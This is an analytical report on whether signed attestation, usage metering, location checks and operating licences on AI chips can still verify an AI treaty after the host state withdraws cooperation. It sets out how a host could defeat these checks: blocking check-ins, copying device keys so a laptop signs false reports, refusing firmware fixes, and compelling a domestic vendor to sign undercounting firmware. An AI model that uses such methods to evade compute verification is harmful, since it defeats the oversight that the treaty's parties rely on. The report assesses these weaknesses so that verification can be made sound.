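# Whether on-chip verification of AI hardware survives a host state's withdrawal of cooperation

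## What do verification features on AI chips report, and how can a host state stop cooperating?

On-chip verification is a proposed method for checking whether a state keeps to an agreement about artificial intelligence (AI). The chips that train and run AI models would produce signed statements of which chip is running which software, how much it has computed and roughly where it is. Researchers have mostly considered the method for enforcing export controls on advanced chips and verifying future treaties that restrict the training of powerful AI systems. The difficulty is that the state being checked controls the buildings that house the chips.

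Suppose that a government joins a treaty that caps the size of AI training runs, and that a data centre on its territory has 100,000 AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips as typical for training a frontier system. The government agrees that every chip will send a signed report once an hour to an international inspectorate, but after a year it decides to stop cooperating. The government is the host state, meaning the state that has the chips on its territory and under its physical control, and the inspectorate is the verifier. What the verifier still knows and what the chips can still do depend on how the host breaks the agreement.

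### How a chip signs a report

An AI accelerator (or AI chip) is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that training and running AI models require. Few companies make them, and O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. Hardware is harder to copy across borders than data or algorithms, so the chip looks like a good place to measure AI computation.

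Each accelerator runs firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls it. Anyone who can rewrite the firmware may be able to make the chip report whatever they like, so manufacturers protect it with secure boot, a start-up check that lets a chip run only firmware signed by an approved party. A digital signature uses two mathematically linked numbers, called keys. The manufacturer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the firmware file. The chip stores the public key, which can check a signature but not make one. If anyone changes a single character of the file, the check fails and the chip does not start.

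Reporting uses the same arithmetic with the roles turned round. Each chip carries a device key, a private key of its own that ideally never leaves the silicon, and the verifier has the matching public key on file. The verifier can then ask for an attestation, a signed report by the chip of its identity and the software it is running:

1. The verifier sends a nonce, which is a fresh random number.
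2. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the firmware it has loaded.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint together with the nonce, using its device key.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the public key on file, the nonce against the one it sent, and the fingerprint against a list of approved firmware versions.

The nonce prevents an operator from recording one good answer and replaying it in later checks. A passed check therefore means that something holding that chip's key signed a statement about approved firmware after the verifier sent its request.

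A report signed with a chip's key shows that something holding the key answered, but not necessarily the chip itself. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting the private key the main security issue for chips that report their location, because anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. The check also covers only the chips that answer. If a data centre has 100,000 listed chips and another 20,000 that nobody listed, all 100,000 reports can be true and the verifier's count of the chips there will still be wrong. O'Gara and colleagues argue that a verifier must therefore also know which devices belong to a cluster and how they are connected.

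Proposals add several features to this base. A usage log is a record of what a chip computed and when, kept by the chip or by something else. Meters on the chip would count, for example, clock cycles or data moved to memory, and the chip would sign the totals. The verifier could add up the totals across the data centre and compare the sum with the treaty's cap.

A location check estimates how far a chip can be from a server by timing the chip's reply. The server sends a challenge, and the chip signs and returns it. Using several servers in known places narrows down the region where the chip could be.

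An operating licence is a signed permission. Without it, a chip stops or slows after a set time or amount of work. Unlike the other features, the licence must come from the verifier or the manufacturer, who can withhold it.

A chip normally reports attestations, usage logs and location checks in check-ins, which are messages it exchanges with the verifier's or manufacturer's server at set intervals. The host state controls the network that carries these messages.

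### Refusal, covert tampering and open takeover

The easiest way for the government to stop cooperating is refusal, which means blocking the messages and leaving the hardware alone. An engineer could probably do this at the firewall in an afternoon without knowing how the chips work. Rejecting firmware updates from abroad is also refusal, since it too only stops messages. The verifier notices at once that the reports have stopped, but the host can offer an innocent reason. Operators of sensitive data centres sometimes disconnect them from the internet for security, and O'Gara and colleagues list the conflict between location checks and this "airgapping" among their open questions.

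A host state that tampers with the chips covertly can keep the reports coming but make them false. Technicians might copy the device keys out of some of the chips, or interfere with the meters so that they undercount. This takes money and skill, but unlike refusal, it lets the state appear to comply. The value of appearing to comply depends on the treaty. The LessWrong essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* considers rules that the United States and China might agree on, and says the need for verification that can withstand an adversary is strongest where secret evasion could give the cheater a strategic advantage.

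In an open takeover, the host state attacks the hardware without needing to hide it. Its engineers open the chips, replace the firmware and cut out whatever part enforces a limit. They can leave scratches and ruin a few thousand chips while they learn how.

A government can pass from one of these to another. It might block the messages on Monday and start on the hardware on Tuesday, and the verifier, which has only silence to go on, could not tell from the chips that anything had changed. (Remote monitoring, which gathers evidence without needing the host's help at the time, might or might not fill the gap.)

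An older classification covers some of the same ground. It comes from CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report that Aarne, Fist and Withers wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. They sort settings by how much attackers will spend and how much they mind discovery, in definitions that O'Gara and colleagues adopt:

- In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery.
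- In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial resources but still want to avoid being caught.
- In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very significant resources and do not care who finds out.

Covert tampering belongs in the covertly adversarial setting and open takeover in the openly adversarial one, but refusal fits none of the settings. It takes as few resources as anything in the minimally adversarial setting, yet a government that silences 100,000 chips at once plainly does not mind being noticed. Refusal does not fit because Aarne, Fist and Withers grade attacks on a mechanism, whereas refusal leaves every component working as designed and stops the chips' messages from reaching the verifier. A chip could therefore be secure against the most determined attacker on the CNAS scale and still give the verifier no new evidence once the host blocks communication.

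The minimally adversarial setting better describes the data centre's first year, when an operator might have slightly understated a figure if that had been easy and safe.

### What the verifier loses in each case

A verifier may want authentic reports, which really come from the chips they name and describe them truthfully. It may want continuing reports, so that it knows about this week as well as last year. Or it may want a limit on what the chips can do, regardless of what anyone reports. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, describes the ideal form of such a limit in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. Under that ideal, the audited party would prove that a machine is physically unable to do the forbidden thing, much as a network cable cannot carry more data than its bandwidth allows.

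When a host state refuses to cooperate, the continuing reports stop. Earlier reports remain as reliable as they were, and their signatures can still be verified. But refusal does not slow the chips, so the amount of unreported computation soon becomes large enough to matter. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible working rate for an H100, the data centre performs about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews the thresholds that regulators have used. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a figure the data centre would reach in three days. It would need 29 days to reach 10²⁶, the level at which a United States executive order of 2023 (which a later order revoked) required developers to report. If a verifier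 waits two weeks to see whether the fault clears, that allows time for a training run of nearly 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

Covert tampering destroys the authenticity of reports without interrupting their supply. If the technicians extract the keys of 10,000 chips and load them onto an ordinary server, the verifier still receives 100,000 reports an hour, all with valid signatures, while a tenth of the chips run whatever the government likes. At the same working rate, those 10,000 chips reach 10²⁵ operations in about a month. The steady flow of reports is harmful because it gives the verifier a reason not to look elsewhere. A host can also covertly tamper with a limit, for instance by disabling the licence check on a few racks, but it still needs false reports to hide what those racks are doing.

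In an open takeover, the host state tries to defeat the limit on the chips' use. By this stage the reports have stopped or nobody believes them, and the only question left is whether the chips will work for the host at all. Operating licences show most clearly how this differs from refusal. If the host only refuses to cooperate, the licence still works, because no renewal arrives and the chips stop or slow when the current allowance runs out. CNAS gives this situation, in which a user refuses to take part in a legally required verification process, as a reason for having licences. In an open takeover, the host attacks the licence mechanism itself. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), in which the engineer James Petrie sets out a licence built on existing firmware protections, lists ways to defeat it. An attacker might run the chip so that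 it never compares its meter with its allowance, disable the part that halts it, or obtain the regulator's private key and issue licences at will.

A host state's refusal to cooperate does little harm to verification if the treaty requires only a trustworthy record up to the day cooperation ends. But if the treaty requires verifying current activity, the host can prevent that by refusing, without tampering with any chips.

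### What is on sale and what is still a design

Some chips can already produce signed reports. CNAS found in 2024 that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the features needed for verification, and that Google used such features to check remotely that nobody had compromised the chips in its own data centres. Nvidia, whose accelerators the United States restricts for export, now offers a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. A small program on the customer's servers streams data to Nvidia's cloud, and Nvidia's attestation service compares the chips' measurements with a reference list. Fleet Intelligence offers attestation for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but only monitoring for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

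Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that its Fleet Intelligence software could show which country a chip was in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Nvidia originally described the software as opt-in and customer-installed. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that at the end of November 2026 the company said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use the software, and that it covered more than 100,000 processors, roughly the number in one data centre of the kind imagined in this report. The Chip Security Act, which would legally require chipmakers to track chips' locations, was still a bill at that point. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that lawmakers hoped to attach the proposals before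 Congress to the annual defence bill.

A customer who installs Fleet Intelligence can presumably remove it, so the product has no technical protection for the continuing supply of reports, which a state's refusal would cut off. A commercial requirement keeps the program running, backed by the prospect of losing Nvidia's goodwill and future supply. That may well be enough for a cloud company, but it is much weaker against a government that can order the company to switch the program off.

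Usage logs are further from ready. The H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power consumption and data passing between chips, but its designers meant them for debugging. Ansari points out that firmware interfaces give access to the counters, which makes them a poor defence against a hostile owner. He rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", his category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

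Operating licences have a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of Intel chips, but for AI accelerators they remain proposals. Nvidia says its tracking software is not a "kill switch", according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. The Chip Security Act would locate chips without disabling them. However, Infobae reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, plans a separate proposal next year that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence.

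Petrie's later design, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), would spread thousands of small security blocks across a chip. Each would independently check whether the authorisation is current, so an attacker would have to defeat more than one. According to Ansari, each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Space on the chip is therefore not the obstacle, since ten thousand blocks would use about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

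CNAS warns that manufacturers do not typically design the commercial versions of on-chip verification features to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. A host state is such an attacker. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden the features. Using figures from the same report, Ansari adds another four years before enough of the world's chips would have the hardened features.

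## Can a chip's signed report be trusted when the host holds the chip?

An attestation depends on a device key that each chip gets at the factory. There the manufacturer also signs a certificate, a small file that links the matching public key to a genuine chip of a particular model. The signing key has its own certificate, signed with a more closely guarded key, and this chain of certificates ends at a root key whose public half the verifier already has. By checking the chain, an inspectorate can accept a report from a chip its staff have never seen.

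### One attestation, from start-up to verdict

*SoK* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026), a survey of 51 designs for protecting computation on accelerators, divides attestation into what happens when the chip starts and what happens when somebody asks for a report.

When chip 48,213 starts, it computes a fingerprint of each piece of firmware before running it, and folds that fingerprint into a small protected register:

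new value = H(old value, fingerprint of the next piece)

H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short string of fixed length and is impractical to reverse. Firmware that loads later can add to the register but cannot return it to an earlier value, so malicious firmware cannot erase the record of its own loading. The chip also records its settings, such as whether a debugging connection is open.

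When the inspectorate's server sends a nonce some hours later, the chip signs it together with the register values and the settings, and returns the signed report with its certificate. The server checks the signature, the nonce and the measurements, and follows the certificate chain up to the manufacturer's root key. It also queries a status service to check whether the manufacturer has withdrawn any certificate in the chain.

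The verifier needs what Wang and colleagues call an "endorser", who stands behind the certificates, and a "reference value provider", who supplies the approved fingerprints. For a commercial chip the manufacturer normally does both jobs, so an inspectorate that uses the commercial system relies on the manufacturer's assurance that the key belongs to a real chip and that the fingerprint belongs to trustworthy firmware. The fingerprint only identifies the firmware, so someone must have read the code to know what it does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, suggests that a verifier who distrusts the manufacturer might take over the authority to approve firmware by revoking the old approval keys.

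Wang and colleagues found complete attestation at only three vendors: Huawei, Graphcore and Nvidia. Of the 44 accelerators they sampled, 34 had no attestation at all, though these 44 included old gaming cards and phone processors that nobody would use to train a frontier model. They report that AMD plans to give future products an open-source root of trust, the component that all later checks rely on.

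### What a valid signature leaves open

The inspectorate can conclude from a valid signature that a genuine chip started up with approved firmware only if it assumes that the signing key never left the chip and that the measuring code recorded the firmware accurately. A host state that wants to cheat will try to extract the key or tamper with the measuring code rather than attack the mathematics of the signature.

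Even if both assumptions hold, the measurements date from start-up. If the approved firmware has a flaw, an engineer could use it to take control of the chip an hour after it starts. The register would still hold the approved values, so the next report would pass.

The report also omits what the chip was working on. The same firmware runs a weather simulation and a prohibited training run, so the firmware's fingerprint cannot distinguish them. Baker and colleagues describe a "workload certificate" that could, in which the chip would sign a statement that a particular model came from particular code and data. Developers have built and released a limited version. The hard part is recognising model weights and data that the operator has disguised.

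Wang and colleagues found a related weakness in existing schemes for attesting tasks on accelerators. Most protect single operations, such as copying a block of memory, but not the order in which they run. An AI model is a long sequence of operations that depend on one another, and a malicious host could insert, change or reorder some of them while each still passed its own check.

A workload certificate also doesn't help if the host hands over only the certificates for permitted work and deletes the rest. Baker and colleagues think secure boot might prevent this, because the chip could be made unable to start without firmware that issues a certificate for every job. That would work only if nobody could switch secure boot off. They count switching it off as tampering, even on chips where the manufacturer offers that option.

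### Why possession matters

Manufacturers sell confidential computing for a different purpose, which is to protect a customer's data on someone else's server. Suppose a hospital wants to analyse patient records on a rented server without letting the cloud company read them. The processor sets up a trusted execution environment (TEE), which isolates the hospital's program and data from the machine's other software, including the software the cloud company uses to run it. Attestation lets the hospital check that it is sending its records to a real TEE.

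The hospital has to worry about hackers on the internet, other customers on the same machine and perhaps a dishonest administrator with software access. It worries much less that the cloud company will take the server to a laboratory to attack the hardware. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024), a draft written for blockchain developers, reports that the security guarantees of current commercial TEEs exclude physical attacks. Some blockchain projects have responded by allowing only TEEs in cloud providers' data centres, which means trusting the provider to guard the hardware.

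In treaty verification, the party that physically holds the chips is also the party under suspicion. A cloud company would gain little by breaking into its own servers and could lose its business, while a host state might gain a secret training run. The state also has laboratories, time and as many spare chips as it is willing to destroy. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want anti-tamper techniques that hold against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states.

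Confidential computing has already worked for AI oversight when all parties cooperated. Baker and colleagues mention a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, used it for confidential safety evaluations with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Such a pilot can show that the protocol runs and that the parties can keep their secrets from each other, but it is weak evidence that the protocol would stop a host from forging the result.

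Bellemare lists six assumptions behind trust in a present-day TEE, and several concern the keys. The user must believe that nobody kept a copy of the chip's root secret during manufacture, and that someone holding the chip cannot extract the secret "cheaply" or "easily". These are words about price, and a price that deters a thief may not deter a government. Phone makers do try to protect their chips against physical attack, and Bellemare notes that researchers have broken those protections as well. One project he cites, SpaceTEE, would put the security module on a small satellite, where nobody can reach it with a probe. (A data centre does not have this option.)

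Some physical weaknesses in a TEE don't matter to a treaty verifier. Wang and colleagues conclude that designers underestimate physical attackers, since more than half of the designs they surveyed leave data exposed in memory or on the connections between components. But much of the danger they describe is that an attacker could read or alter a customer's data, and in our example the host state owns the data. The verifier needs to stop the host from reading the device key or altering the measuring code. The H100's memory is also less exposed than most because it sits in stacks inside the chip's package, which Wang and colleagues rate as facing minimal physical threats.

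Even if the accelerator is secure, the server around it may not be. Of the 51 designs, 42 rely on the TEE of the server's main processor. When the accelerator and main processor attest together, as the H100 can with Intel's processors, a service run by the processor's manufacturer relays the requests and results, and everyone has to trust that manufacturer fully. Wang and colleagues say one possible attack is to send a task to a different or imitation device. Baker and colleagues have the same doubts about the cluster's other high-performance processors as about its AI chips.

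### What an extracted key can do

Suppose the government's engineers extract the device key of chip 48,213 and copy it to a laptop. They write a short program that waits for a nonce, attaches the approved measurements from an old report and signs the result. The certificate chain is genuine, the status service lists no problem with the chip, the nonce is fresh and the measurements are on the approved list. The signature is also valid, and because the laptop performs the same calculation with the same key as the chip, examining the signature cannot reveal which device made it.

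The program can also sign false usage totals. At the working rate assumed earlier, the chip performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and the laptop can report a hundredth of that. The engineers can leave the chip's approved firmware running and discard the truthful report it produces. The attestation will not reveal the false total, though evidence from outside the chip, such as the building's electricity use, might.

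The number of chips that one stolen key can impersonate depends on what the verifier checks. If the inspectorate keeps a list of 100,000 public keys and expects one report from each, a laptop holding the stolen key can stand in for only one chip. If it accepts every report with a valid certificate and does not check for repeated keys, the same laptop could stand in for a whole hall of machines.

The theft also casts doubt on earlier reports, because the inspectorate does not know when the key was extracted. If it learns in December that the host has a copy, it may be unsure about every report the chip has signed since it was delivered.

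If the chip's manufacturer is based in the host state, the host might not need to extract keys from the chip. It could order the company to keep copies of device keys, or to certify keys that belong to no chip. Baker and colleagues list untrusted supply chains among the basic problems of on-chip verification, especially between the United States and China, and suggest that disclosing designs extensively and inspecting finished hardware might address them. Changing an existing chip's design would at least be hard to keep secret. One of their interviewees, who had worked in hardware manufacturing, said that many people in the company would normally know about it.

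### How well commercial protections have held

Baker and colleagues call the record of hardware security features "mixed at best". In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's version of the Trusted Platform Module, a component for storing keys and measurements, despite its high security certification. Researchers have found many vulnerabilities in SGX, Intel's TEE from 2015. Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia have had failures in secure boot. One hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken every hardware security module (a device built only to guard keys) they had got hold of.

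Hardware security has improved in places. Bypassing an iPhone's secure boot was common in the early 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that haven't been updated for several years. This improvement took many years of work by Apple, a rich company whose customers care about the phone's security. AI chips have had less of this attention. Nvidia's processors have no region dedicated solely to security, and the company told customers that it had no bug bounty programme, which is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Such programmes rarely pay more than $100,000 even for the worst hardware flaws, and a state might spend far more to find one itself.

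The most recent cases come from Intel, which publishes comparisons with its competitors, and should be read with that in mind. *Breaking the Root of Trust* (Bryant, 2026), written by an Intel employee, describes five serious flaws in AMD processors.

- RMPocalypse, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in October 2025, let malicious software in control of a server corrupt the table that protects each customer's memory.
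- A flaw in the RDSEED instruction, which a Linux engineer at Meta found in 2025, could produce predictable values where cryptography needs random ones, so that an attacker might infer keys.
- SinkClose, disclosed in 2024, let an attacker who already had high privileges install software beneath the operating system, and AMD put it down to improper validation of a processor setting.
- EntrySign, which Google researchers disclosed in March 2025, let an attacker forge updates to the processor's own internal code.
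- StackWarp, which a team mainly from the German research centre CISPA discovered, let a malicious host take over a program inside a TEE.

Bryant does not describe any of these attacks as requiring someone to open the machine. Several require privileged control of the server, which an outside hacker must first gain but a host state has from the day of delivery. A low severity score may therefore understate the risk to a verifier. StackWarp scores only 3.2 out of 10, but Bryant notes that it matters where the user does not trust the host, as is the case for a treaty verifier.

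Counts of flaws are harder to interpret, because a high count can mean a badly made product or a company that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's figure of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Intel's summary of its 2024 figures also lists 18 vulnerabilities in Nvidia's graphics processors, all high-severity. According to Windows Central's *Intel's bold security claims*, Intel added that AMD had marked 78 vulnerabilities as "no fix planned". For 2023 to 2025, Intel (2026) counts seven times as many root-of-trust firmware vulnerabilities at AMD as at Intel, and 77% more in confidential computing firmware.

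Intel fixed 21 hardware vulnerabilities in 2024, all of them found by its own staff, SecurityWeek reported. Bryant presents this as a sign of how difficult hardware flaws are to find and how well Intel looks for them. Baker and colleagues cite the same figure to support academics' complaint that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. The figure fits both readings, but the second is more worrying for a verifier, because a host state's laboratory is also an outside laboratory and will not publish its results.

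The tallies probably also understate physical attacks, because a vendor has little reason to count them as flaws in a product it never claimed would resist them. Intel's 2026 report ends with the standard legal notice that "no product or component can be absolutely secure," and a treaty should start from the same assumption.

### Breaking one chip and breaking thousands

A defender of on-chip verification can accept most of this and still reply that a host would have to break thousands of chips to train a model in secret. Laboratories break individual devices under good conditions, often after months of work.

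The reply is right about some flaws and wrong about others. The host's total cost is roughly

F + n × c

where F is the cost of finding a method, n is the number of chips it needs and c is the cost of applying the method to each one. A state can afford a large F. The reply therefore depends on c staying high.

Some attacks do take a lot of effort per chip (a high c). Suppose someone has to remove each chip, work on it with delicate equipment and put it back, and that this takes two technicians one day, a figure invented to show the scale. At the working rate assumed earlier, the host needs about 3,200 chips to reach 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, and a hundred technicians could prepare them in 64 days. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in 90 days requires about 32,000 chips, which would take the same hundred technicians nearly two years to prepare. Effort per chip is therefore a real obstacle to the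 larger run but a fairly modest one to the smaller. Which run matters depends on where the treaty sets its cap.

If a hundred technicians work on getting round on-chip features, all of them know about the attempt. Baker and colleagues argue that such attempts create potential whistleblowers and targets for foreign intelligence services. This risk of exposure may be a better protection than the difficulty of the work.

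Raising c, the cost of extracting a key, helps only up to a point. If extracting a key costs more than buying another chip and keeping it off the list, the host will do that instead, provided it can find a seller. Baker and colleagues use a price of $30,000 for an H100. Past that point, making keys harder to extract adds little unless the verifier can also account for every chip the factory makes.

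Other flaws have a c close to zero. Each chip has its own device key, but all chips of a generation have the same circuits and the same permanent start-up code protecting that key. If software alone can exploit a mistake in either, an engineer who has succeeded on one chip can send the same program to the other 99,999 overnight, without a technician handling any of them.

The EntrySign flaw affected AMD's main processors from the Zen 1 generation to Zen 5. AMD used proper digital signatures for updates, but the check on them relied on a secret shared across processors, and one weak step in that check undid the protection. A large manufacturer can therefore carry such a mistake through several generations before outsiders disclose it. EntrySign did not involve AI accelerators, so it is not evidence that Nvidia's chips contain an equivalent flaw.

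A shared flaw may also be permanent. Manufacturers can correct some firmware, but once a chip has left the factory they cannot change its circuits or the code in its read-only memory. Replacing the chips in the imagined data centre would cost $3 billion at $30,000 each. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. By one estimate, Nvidia shipped about that many data-centre processors in 2023. Baker and colleagues think that, without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms will probably have irreparable flaws that let a host bypass them, though they say existing mechanisms may prove secure enough.

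### Withdrawing trust from a key

When a manufacturer or verifier learns that someone has stolen a device key, it can revoke the key by publishing a signed notice that nobody should trust its certificate any more. The status service then returns a warning for that key, and its reports fail from then on. If the same key is used in two data centres at once, the inspectorate can revoke it the same day and lose reports from one chip out of 100,000.

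The inspectorate can revoke a stolen key only if it knows which key was stolen. A careful host will not use the key in two places. It will replace the chip's answers with answers from a laptop that holds the key, so the inspectorate still sees one reply per chip. Suppose a defector reveals that the host has opened 3,200 chips, but the defector does not know their serial numbers. Any single report still has a 97% chance of being genuine. But the inspectorate is looking for a hidden training run, and the opened chips, 3% of the total, are enough for one of 10²⁵ operations. The inspectorate could send people to examine the hardware, if the host lets them in.

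The inspectorate could instead revoke all 100,000 keys, but it would then lose the true reports along with the false ones. If the cause was a flaw shared by the whole generation, the inspectorate would have to revoke the keys for that model everywhere to be consistent, including in states that had done nothing wrong. It might hesitate for months before doing that, and the host can rely on that delay.

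Revoking a chip's certificate also does not stop or slow its computing, unless the chip needs a licence that someone can withhold too. Revocation is a serious penalty for a host that wants to appear compliant, but not for one that has already decided to leave the treaty.

If the manufacturer can correct the flaw in firmware, the verifier can take the less drastic step of removing the old version from its list of approved fingerprints, so that only chips with the corrected version pass. But a key that the host copied before the correction still works, and a laptop with that key can sign the new fingerprint as easily as the old one, so the chips need new keys too. To issue a new key remotely, the manufacturer has to be sure that it is communicating with the real chip. A signature with the old key is not enough proof, because the laptop can produce one too. The exchange is safe only if the chip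 has a deeper secret that the flaw did not expose, and it also requires the host to install the update.

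## What changes if the host alters the firmware or refuses updates?

A manufacturer can repair a flaw in a chip's firmware only if the owner installs the repair, and a host state can tell owners not to. The state's engineers might also install unapproved firmware or reinstall an older signed version with a known flaw. Secure boot blocks unapproved firmware and rollback protection blocks older versions, but neither makes an owner install an update.

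### What secure boot and rollback protection stop

On Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, secure boot begins in a separate security processor. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, this processor starts as soon as the chip has power and runs from read-only memory. It checks the signature on the next piece of firmware before running it, and that piece checks and loads the one after. Firmware that the host's engineers wrote would fail the check because they do not have the manufacturer's private key.

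Hardware often lets its owner disable secure boot, though. A verifier therefore needs to know that the approved firmware was running continuously, not just when the hourly report was due. Baker and colleagues suggest an irreversible hardware counter that goes up with every clock cycle the chip runs without properly signed firmware. The verifier could also send queries at random times and demand quick answers, but that may not work in a data centre cut off from outside networks for security. Some manufacturers have tried to remove the option to disable secure boot with a firmware update, but left exploitable flaws.

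Secure boot does not stop old firmware, since the manufacturer's signature on it is still genuine. For rollback protection, the manufacturer gives each version a number and the chip keeps a counter, often in fuses, which it can burn but never restore. Nvidia's *Ratcheting*, which documents the feature for the company's automotive chips, gives the rule. If s is the firmware's number and h is the counter, the chip starts only if

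s ≥ h

Nvidia burns some of these fuses on its production line. Newer firmware can burn others after sale, raising the counter if the firmware starts and its own number is higher. In the automotive design, the customer has to opt in to this.

Nvidia publishes less about its data-centre chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) quotes a product brief that lists rollback protection as an H100 feature. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says that, for customers who use Secure AI, going back from Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported". That could mean the chip refuses the older firmware, or only that Nvidia will not help anyone who installs it.

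### A host that stays on version 5

Suppose all 100,000 chips in the data centre run firmware version 5, with their counters at 5. A researcher finds a flaw that lets whoever controls the server take over the firmware after it has started. The manufacturer releases version 6, which fixes the flaw. The inspectorate asks the host to install it, but the host refuses.

Secure boot still accepts version 5 because its signature is valid, and rollback protection accepts it because its version number is not below the counter. Version 6 could block version 5 by raising the counter to 6, but only on a chip that has started version 6. If the host never installs version 6, its chips keep running version 5 as before.

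The hourly reports also continue. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists what an attestation result for one of its chips contains, including the firmware version, whether secure boot is on, and whether the certificate for that version's reference measurements is valid, expired or revoked. The inspectorate could therefore learn, correctly, that chip 48,213 runs version 5 and that the manufacturer no longer stands behind version 5. It can believe the version number if other code measured version 5 before version 5 ran. But the usage total in the same report comes from version 5 itself, and anyone who has exploited the flaw can set it to whatever they like. (If the flaw also exposes the device key, the version number is worthless too.)

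Refusing an update is therefore as easy as blocking messages but does the kind of damage that covert tampering does.

The inspectorate can still use the version number to identify chips that haven't been updated. Suppose the host updates 90,000 chips and leaves 10,000 on version 5, citing a shortage of technicians. The inspectorate knows which 10,000 they are, which it would not know if the host had secretly opened them. It can ignore their usage totals and count them as if they had spent every hour on prohibited training. At the working rate assumed earlier, that adds about 10²⁵ operations a month to the host's total. The host may object that this is unfair, but it can have the chips counted normally again by installing version 6.

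A report of version 6 from the other 90,000 chips is not quite enough either, because an operator can return a chip to version 5 after sending the report if its counter is still at 5. Petrie therefore wants attestations to include the counter's value. He also points out that a chip last updated before the flawed release can still install that release. A chip with its counter at 3 will start version 3, 4, 5 or 6, so its owner can pick the weakest.

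A host can have honest reasons to delay an update. New firmware may have faults. Nvidia advises customers who use one of its security modes to avoid Hopper firmware 1.6.0, which might make a chip drop its connection to the server during start-up. Rollback protection may also prevent an operator who installs a bad release from going back to a good one. A treaty would have to allow some time for testing, but if it allowed 30 days, the data centre could perform just over 10²⁶ operations before the host was in breach.

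When commercial attestation fails, the customer is responsible for the remedy. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users to update the firmware if its certificate has expired or is invalid, and to find a replacement if the device's own certificate has one of these problems. If the measurements do not match and a reset does not help, it tells them to stop using the device and report the problem to the machine's owner, which under a treaty would be the host state or someone who answers to it.

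### Flaws that no update can repair

Sometimes no update can fix a flaw, because it is in the chip's circuits or its permanent start-up code. Manufacturers make that code unalterable to protect the check on which all later checks depend, so they cannot correct it themselves. Baker and colleagues mention Apple's read-only start-up code, in which researchers found flaws that no update could remove. Rollback protection may not help, because the start-up code can be what compares the firmware's version number with the counter.

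A manufacturer can sometimes write firmware that avoids a faulty circuit, but the host has to install it. Baker and colleagues list three options for hardware flaws. One is to stop using the chips, but a host that will not install an update is unlikely to scrap 100,000 of them. The others are to revoke the chips' keys or to verify by methods that do not rely on the hardware.

### Blocking chips with old firmware

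In their 2024 report for CNAS, Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed putting a hardened security module in every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware was valid and up to date, so if someone found a flaw, users would have "no choice but to update". Requiring current firmware goes beyond secure boot, which checks who signed the firmware, and rollback protection, which checks that it is not older than the version recorded in the counter.

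A chip cannot detect by itself that firmware version 6 exists, and the host controls the network that would deliver the notice. If the module runs version 5 until it receives notice of a newer version, the host can withhold the notice and keep version 5 indefinitely. To work against a host that refuses updates, the module must stop running unless its approval is renewed. For example, approval for version 5 might expire after 60 days unless a newly signed message extended it, so the module would be enforcing a kind of operating licence.

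The module would also have circuits and permanent code of its own, and a flaw in those could be beyond repair.

### Who holds the signing key

So far the host has not been able to get its own firmware signed. Whether it can do so depends largely on where the chip's designer is based.

A host that bought its chips from a foreign company would have to steal the firmware-signing key or recruit someone with access to it. Petrie warns of both, including an employee who adds a backdoor or produces a modified version. A stolen signing key is much more dangerous than a stolen device key, because every chip that accepts the key will boot firmware signed with it. Baker and colleagues regard revocation as a common safeguard that keeps stolen keys from creating permanent vulnerabilities. But a host that declines updates can keep the revocation from reaching its chips.

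If the designer is under the host's jurisdiction, the host can order the company to sign a version 7 of the firmware that counts only half of the chip's work, without stealing the signing key or finding a flaw. Secure boot accepts the signature, and the version number is higher than the counter. If the company also supplies the reference measurements, it can add version 7 to the approved list, and the report passes every check. China would be in this position with chips from Huawei, and the United States with chips from Nvidia, so an agreement between the two would have to deal with both cases.

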